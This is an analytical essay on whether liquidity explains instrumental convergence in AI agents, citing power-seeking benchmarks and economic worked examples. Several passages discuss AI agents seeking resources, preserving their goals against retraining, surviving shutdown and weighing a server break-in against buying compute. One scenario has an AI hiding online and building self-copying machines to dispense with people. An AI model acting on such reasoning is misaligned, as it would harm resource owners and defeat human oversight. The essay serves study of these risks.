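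Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, come closer to testing the claim about resources. They gave seven models control of a simulated Linux computer and asked them to do ordinary maintenance, such as configuring a server or setting up a user account. Each model did ten runs of ten tasks under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. An AI judge compared what the model did with the minimum the task required. Resource acquisition included hoarding, collecting unnecessary data and exploring the network without a reason.

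Nobody told the models to acquire resources in these tasks, and they rarely did, at an average rate of 0.87%. GPT-5 mini, at 3.7%, accounted for more than half of that, and none of the other six models exceeded 0.8%. The judge flagged 51 tasks for power-seeking of any kind, and human reviewers agreed on 40 of them, or 1.4% of the total.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall rate, 5.6% after correcting for the judge's mistakes. Azarm and colleagues attribute much of this to confusion. The model could see the names of later tasks, and it sometimes guessed what they involved and began working on them before being asked. An observer could easily mistake this for an attempt to gain influence.

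They then told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire more privileges and expand the scope of its work. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs for power-seeking, though this can't be compared directly with the rates above, which are per task. On the same scale as before, the model's average score for resource acquisition rose from 0.003 without the instruction to 0.074 with it. So the model could gather more than it needed, but seldom did so without being told to.

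Models sought power more often on harder tasks. The rate was 8.7% when a model took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% when it took five or fewer, though confusion may also explain part of the difference. We might expect agents to look for extra resources when they are struggling, because that is when the resources are most likely to help.

These low rates are reassuring about how the tested models behave in routine work, but they don't refute instrumental convergence. An agent given ten short tasks has little time to use anything it saves. The judge also didn't count some standard uses of administrator privileges as power-seeking, and newer models have been released since the test.

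InstrumentalEval, another benchmark, uses 76 tasks to measure whether a model's answers contain the kind of reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) uses it to track a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through training. The paper focuses on a stage that rewards the model for answers a computer can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. If rewarding success encourages agents to seek whatever helps them succeed, one might expect this stage to make the reasoning that InstrumentalEval measures more common.

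| Stage of training | Share of answers with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferred and rejected answers | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of training on checkable answers | 46.1% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate rose early but ended at less than half its starting value. A larger version of the model also finished lower, at 22.4% compared with 35.5% after learning from examples. The exact percentages are uncertain, since a single task changes the rate by 1.3 points and two AI judges agreed on only 69% of answers on average.

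It is also unclear how far these results apply to resources. Alparslan and colleagues scored the model's written answers rather than its actions. None of the benchmark's six categories is simply gathering money or compute, and the closest are hacking into computer systems and running extra copies of itself. More than half of the prompts used openly harmful language, which could also have affected the answers, although the researchers found that it didn't explain the fall during training.

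Simulated economies give agents more time to accumulate resources, but many of these simulations make accumulation part of the goal. In E-Commerce Bench, for example, the task was to make money, so we can't infer from a model's success that it would seek money to achieve an unrelated goal.

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) describes a setting better suited to testing this. In it, 100 agents trade for 26 simulated weeks, with every payment recorded. The benchmark is human spending from windfalls, which is typically between 20% and 50% of the gain. If agents with very different goals all kept nearly all of a windfall, though they hadn't been told to save and had more than enough for their likely bills, that would be much better evidence of convergence than a high score in a business game.

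We would also need to know why they kept it. *Human Values Matter* (2026) separates agents that gather resources to avoid starving from those that want a surplus or more control over others. An agent is preserving itself if it takes food when it has none, and seeking power if it attacks others when it already has plenty. By this standard, the furniture seller's $3,000 reserve against missed payments would be a precaution, and only money beyond any plausible need would count as surplus.

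Some models take more than they should even when there is plenty. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) put models in a simulation where they could share resources fairly, cooperate, or exploit others in ways that harmed people. With abundant resources, some models committed almost no violations, while others committed as many as 36 in one simulation. Such large differences suggest that a model's training matters at least as much as any general pressure to acquire resources.

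A group of agents can also deplete a shared resource even if each takes only what its work requires. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) treats such overuse as a failure of coordination. It discusses an earlier experiment, GovSim, in which most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a shared renewable resource. To tell poor coordination from hoarding, an experiment would have to record what each agent still held after finishing its work.

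## Does liquidity explain instrumental convergence?

The theorems about instrumental convergence suggest that nearly every agent would rather have $20,000 than $10,000, but they don't address whether it would keep $10,000 as cash or as chip time. The economics of liquidity does bear on that choice. Combining the two doesn't establish that ease of exchange is the reason agents with different goals gather resources, above all money.

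### The argument by premises

Economists and philosophers have supplied parts of this argument, but none seems to have put it all together, so the version below is a reconstruction. Tarsney comes closest. He suggests that money, energy or compute could help an agent with whatever goals it sets itself, but his argument doesn't depend on how easy they are to exchange.

1. A liquid holding buys nearly everything that an equal value of any specific asset could provide.
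2. Agents whose goals we don't know tend to prefer wider option sets.
3. What these agents need is for sale.
4. They understand all this and act on it.

So agents with different goals will hold the same liquid assets.

### Most goals, but nobody's first choice

In the earlier example, a specific good was worth 110 to an agent that needed it and 60 to one that had to resell it, while a liquid asset would later buy 98 worth of any good.

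Suppose there are three such goods, A, B and C, and each agent's goal requires exactly one of them. We think a given agent is equally likely to need any of the three.

| Holding | Agent that needs A | Agent that needs B | Agent that needs C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good A | 110 | 60 | 60 | 77 |
| Liquid asset | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |

The liquid asset is better than good A for two goals in three, but an agent that needs A does better with A. As with cash and chip time, neither option set contains the other, so Tarsney's results about larger option sets don't apply.

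The majority shrinks if agents can make some use of every good. Suppose each good's usefulness to an agent is a random number between 0 and 1, and an agent with the liquid asset buys whichever good is most useful to it. Good A is then the better holding whenever it is at least 89% as useful as the agent's favourite, so the liquid asset is better only about 59% of the time.

A bigger problem is that agents normally have more than two things to choose from. If B and C are also on sale today, an agent that needs B can buy B and get 110. Two out of three agents would prefer the liquid asset to A, B or C when it is compared with each one separately, but it is nobody's first choice, so no agent will hold it if they all know what they need.

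So it matters what we compare the liquid asset with. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to promote a goal. On one natural account, something promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. Having $10,000 in cash promotes almost any goal compared with having nothing, but it may make the reef agent less likely to complete its map than a booking on the survey boat would.

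### Two kinds of uncertainty

The averages in the table describe our uncertainty about an agent's goal, but liquidity is valuable to an agent because the agent itself is uncertain about what it will need. The two kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse because both involve not knowing what an agent will want to buy.

Keynes gives an example of the agent's kind of uncertainty. Someone who skips dinner today to save money has not necessarily decided to have dinner or buy boots next week or next year. If they had decided to buy boots, they could order them now.

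We can be uncertain about an agent's goals without the agent being uncertain about what it will need, and vice versa. The institute knows exactly what the reef agent wants, which is a finished map, but the agent still holds money because a storm could change what it needs to buy. In the opposite case, a hundred agents have sealed instructions. Each knows from its own instructions exactly which item it must have next month, but nobody else has seen them. We know almost nothing about these agents' goals, yet they have no reason to keep a liquid reserve, so each buys its own item.

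| | Agent knows what it will need | Agent is unsure what it will need |
|---|---|---|
| We know its goal | Holds that item | Holds money |
| We don't know its goal | Holds an item we can't predict | Holds money |

The agent's holdings depend only on the column. Our ignorance of its goal makes its holdings harder to predict, but it doesn't give the agent any reason to prefer money.

The argument has a gap, because the premise about option sets concerns agents whose goals we don't know, while the conclusion follows only if the agents are also unsure what they will need. Suppose each agent has a 60% chance of needing its favourite good and otherwise needs one of the other two. Buying the favourite is then worth 90 on average, so every agent holds the liquid asset, whichever good it favours. If the probability is 80%, buying the favourite is worth 100, and every agent buys its favourite instead.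 A fairly modest change in what the agents know about their own futures is therefore enough to end their convergence on the liquid asset.

Some AI agents know roughly as little about their future goals as we do. A general-purpose assistant may have no idea what its next user will ask for. If it thinks A, B and C are equally likely, the averages in the first table apply to it, and it should clearly hold the liquid asset. The argument therefore works best for agents that take on many unrelated tasks and carry a balance from one task to the next.

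This works only if the assistant's final goal, such as doing whatever its users ask, stays the same. Suppose the theorem prover expects its developer to retrain it next week to care only about selling furniture. If it saved $10,000, its successor would spend the money on selling furniture, so its present goal is better served by spending the money on proofs now. An agent that is unsure what it will need later has a reason to save, but expecting its final goal to change is usually a reason not to.

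### What agents do not buy

Survival comes first on most lists of convergent instrumental goals, and agents don't usually buy it. Tarsney explains why survival is useful without referring to a market. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so it has only one lottery over outcomes left. A surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it also has other options.

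Money can sometimes help an agent survive, for instance by paying a hosting bill. But if the retailer decides to replace the furniture seller with a newer model, the $10,000 in the seller's account won't prevent that, especially since the money belongs to the retailer. An agent also has less reason to save if it expects to be shut down before it can spend its savings.

Keeping one's goals is similar. Gallow considers an agent that can either keep its present desires and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it choose the first prize. Because the agent might care about whether its desires change as well as which prize it gets, there are three possible outcomes, and it keeps its desires in two of them. If each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, the agent has a two-thirds chance of choosing to keep its desires. This choice doesn't involve buying anything,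 so it would be the same if money didn't exist.

Philosophers disagree about whether rational agents must try to keep their goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require them to. If that is right, goal preservation may not be convergent, for reasons unrelated to liquidity.

Information is a mixed case because much of it is free, but some, such as a sonar database, has a price. Tarsney points out that free information never takes away an option, because an agent can always act as if it hadn't learned anything. That gives agents with almost any goal a reason to gather it.

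Permissions are often not for sale either. Arbel and colleagues count rights among the resources agents need, such as a licence to operate heavy machinery or access to investments open only to approved investors. A person can qualify for certain private investments by being rich enough, but nobody can get a forklift licence just by offering to pay more.

In Arbel and colleagues' proposed companies, money might not be the usual reward for work. The AI "employees" would have no legal identity of their own, so they couldn't hold money, and the company would instead let them use some of its resources for their own goals. An agent rewarded this way could have a wide choice of resources to use and still have no liquid asset to take elsewhere.

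The risk of losing access to sellers can reverse the choice in the worked example. With a two-in-three chance of needing the good, buying it early is worth about 93 and waiting is worth 98. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that, by next month, the agent can neither buy nor sell. Waiting is then worth about 88, while buying early is worth about 91 because the agent can still use the good if it needs it. An agent that doubts its future access to markets should therefore hold less money and more of the specific goods it may need.

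### Convergence without trade

Liquidity isn't necessary for instrumental convergence in general, because agents can converge on gathering resources even if they can't trade. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's toy world, an agent burned bits for energy although it had nobody to sell energy to. An agent on a deserted planet might likewise build solar panels for almost any large project.

Liquidity could still be the main reason for convergence among agents that do operate in a market. How far this applies to powerful agents depends on whether they would keep trading.

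Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, argues that AI agents would have good reason to preserve the human economy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares left out the possibility that an agent breaks down. A real AI system runs on chips that fail, in buildings that people maintain, with electricity from power plants it may not fully understand. If it damaged the economy around it, it might be unable to replace a processor. Neyer, who worked on data-centre reliability at Google, gives the example of unplugging and reconnecting optical cables, which is very hard to get a robot to do reliably. People already do this work cheaply, so supporting them may itself be a convergent instrumental goal.

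Richard Ngo replied that Neyer's argument is a good one against an AI system killing everyone suddenly, but not against one gradually automating people's work until it no longer needs them. Ngo also noted that rulers have often got cheap labour by enslaving people. Donald Hobson thought an advanced system would soon stop relying on human-made chips. In one of Hobson's scenarios, the system hides online, earns money by selling computer games, and uses a small robotics company to build machines that can copy themselves, after which it has no use for people.

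Both sides could be right about different periods. Even Hobson's system starts by earning money, because at first it needs things that only people can supply. Once it can make everything itself, money is useless to it. Liquidity would then explain what the system held early on, but not what it did later. How long the early period would last is an empirical question, and Neyer's cables are a reason to think it might be longer than Hobson expects.

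### When taking is cheaper than buying

An agent may also prefer to take something that is for sale rather than buy it. Suppose an agent that cares only about its goal wants chip time that costs $5,000 and is worth $6,000 to it. If it buys the time, it gains $1,000. It could instead break into a server, which would take effort worth $500 and has an 80% chance of working. If the break-in fails, the agent gets no chip time and loses all its savings.

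| Savings at risk | Average gain from buying | Average gain from breaking in |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | Cannot buy | $4,300 |
| $10,000 | $1,000 | $2,300 |
| $16,500 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $50,000 | $1,000 | Loss of $5,700 |

In this example, having money makes an agent more likely to trade, because the agent can afford to and has something to lose. But this depends on somebody being able to catch the agent and take its savings. If the chance of failure were 1% instead of 20%, even the agent with $50,000 would do better to break in.

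An agent that expected to seize most of what it needed would have little reason to hold money. It would want whatever made seizing things easier or resistance harder, and it might want to get rid of assets that others could freeze. Dollars would also be useless if the people who accept them were gone. As Thorstad notes, Gallow makes the more general point that disempowering humanity could close off options by leaving an agent with fewer others to interact with. A plan to take over by force would therefore involve converting money into physical assets at some stage.

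Thorstad's bank example suggests that most agents might never seriously consider theft. That would strengthen the argument from liquidity, because an agent that respects other people's property has to buy what it needs.

### Agents that are too large for the market

A very large agent's money can be much less liquid than a small agent's. Suppose the owners of a certain chip would sell the first one for $50,000 and each further one for $1 more than the one before.

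| Amount spent | Chips at the starting price | Chips it actually gets |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 100 | About 100 |
| $5 billion | 100,000 | About 62,000 |
| $50 billion | 1 million | About 270,000 |

The agent with $5 billion gets only 62% of what it would get at the starting price. In the worked example, this lowers the value of waiting from 98 to about 62.

A large agent might avoid this by ordering chips over several years, before it knows whether it will need them. Selling so many unwanted chips would also lower the price, so suppose they resell for 30 instead of 60. Buying early is then worth 30 + 80p, where p is the chance of needing the chips. This is more than 62 if p is above 40%, whereas a small agent should buy early only if p is above 76%. So a large agent should commit to specific assets sooner, even though both its money and its chips have become harder to exchange.

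Many small agents can have the same effect as one large agent. Keynes pointed out that the public can't increase the total amount of cash by wanting to hold more of it. If a million agents try to swap their sofas for dollars, somebody else has to give up dollars and take the sofas. Sofas get cheaper, or the interest on lending money rises, until enough holders are content with something other than cash. Banks and stablecoin issuers can create more money than Keynes's simple account allows, but convergence is still limited, because if cash becomes popular enough, its holders give up a lot by holding it.

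Keynes also thought that a financial system is more stable when people disagree about the future. If everyone shares the same opinion, a small change can start a rush into cash. Agents that run on the same model could all make the same forecast and start such a rush, which an observer could easily mistake for evidence that agents with different goals converge on money.

### Agents that do not act on the argument

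The last premise requires agents to notice that liquid assets would help them. Arbital argues, for example, that an agent won't see getting more compute as a useful strategy unless it understands that it is a program and that it tends to achieve more when it runs on more compute. To value money in the same way, an agent has to know that it can spend money, that its plans might change, and that selling the wrong asset would be costly. Current language models can explain all of this, but that doesn't show that they would use it when planning a budget.

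Agents might also gather a resource without following the argument. Thorstad describes an experiment in which researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys. The agent learned to seek keys as well as to open chests, and when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

Something similar could happen with money. If developers trained agents on thousands of tasks in which a higher bank balance meant a better score, some agents might come to want a high balance for its own sake. They would all hold money, but not because it is liquid. They would behave differently from agents that held money as a means when a good opportunity to spend it arose. A reef agent that held money as a means would hire the boat on the first calm day, but one that wanted money for its own sake would not.

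Thorstad expects capable systems with broad training to make this kind of mistake less often, since any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring the chests would be wrong. That seems plausible for keys but less obvious for money, because people often treat a larger bank balance as a success in itself, and a model could learn this habit from them.

### How much, and in what form

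Keynes separates a saver's decision about how much to keep for later from the decision about what form to keep it in, such as cash or a loan. He notes that a person who hoards cash earns no interest, even though they are saving just as much as before.

Liquidity mainly affects which assets an agent holds, rather than how much it holds. Suppose the furniture seller saves $2,000 of this month's income and the theorem prover saves $8,000, and both keep all of it in dollars. The argument from liquidity would correctly predict that they hold dollars, but it wouldn't explain why one saved four times as much as the other. Bostrom's claim is mostly about the amount, since he expects a superintelligence to keep gathering resources without limit, whatever mix of assets it holds. The danger to people also depends mostly on the amount, since an agent with only $2,000 in savings is no threat, even if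 it holds all of it in cash.

Liquidity can reduce the amount an agent needs. Suppose exactly one of three emergencies will happen, and each requires 100 worth of a different good. An agent that can't trade has to store all three goods, worth 300 in total, while one that can trade needs only about 102 in money, including the 2% it loses when it buys. If liquidity were the main reason for gathering resources, we might expect agents in a good market to gather less than agents that can't trade.

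Liquidity can also increase what an agent collects. If someone offered the theorem prover a warehouse of free sofas, it would have no reason to accept unless it could sell them. A market gives every agent a reason to collect things that only other agents can use, so an agent with an unlimited goal could end up with more in total.

However, liquidity makes no difference to an agent that already has enough. If the reef agent has finished its map and wants nothing else, it has no use for the sofas or the money from selling them.

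### Is versatility the deeper cause?

One might reply that the important property is versatility. Agents want things that serve many purposes, and money does that in a market. An agent cut off from every market would still want electricity, but its dollars would be worthless, because dollars are useful only when other people have things like sofas, boats and chips to sell.

This reply is right that something more basic than liquidity explains convergence, since agents can converge without trade. But versatility can't explain why anyone holds money, because a dollar in a bank account has almost no direct use. Money and electricity both give an agent flexibility, but the agent can use electricity directly, whereas the flexibility of money depends on what others will give for it.

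Versatility and liquidity lead to different predictions. If cloud companies started letting customers resell reserved chip time at close to the full price, the chip time would be no more useful for running an agent than before. Agents that valued it only for its versatility would therefore hold the same amount. If they also cared about liquidity, the furniture seller and the reef agent would hold more, because they could sell what they didn't need. If agents learned that all markets would close for a month, we would expect them to still want electricity because it is versatile, but to spend their dollars before the closure because dollars would stop being liquid.

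An observer who saw agents with many different goals securing chip time today might conclude that they were using it as money, when they only needed it to keep running.

### The charge that the argument is empty

Gallow raises a more general worry about arguments of this kind. If "power" means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then power is useful by definition. But birthday candles that you can get without giving anything up are useful in the same sense, and nobody predicts that superintelligent machines will collect them.

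Tarsney replies that his results are simple but not empty. They imply that agents would give something up or take some risk to get a better position, and they cover particular goals, such as survival, that might otherwise seem unrelated.

Another defence of the argument from liquidity is that we can measure liquidity without knowing what any agent wants. A sofa's buying and selling prices differ by the same amount whether its owner wants to furnish an office or prove a theorem. So the claim that agents prefer liquid assets doesn't just mean that they prefer whatever is useful to them, and it could turn out to be false.

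For example, researchers could give two groups of agents the same mixture of goals and the same $10,000, then tell one group exactly what it would have to buy next month and tell the other only on the day. If agents hold money for its liquidity, the informed group should spend most of its money early on specific goods, while the other keeps a reserve. If both groups kept equally large balances, they would have to be holding money for some other reason, such as a habit from training or a wish for money itself.
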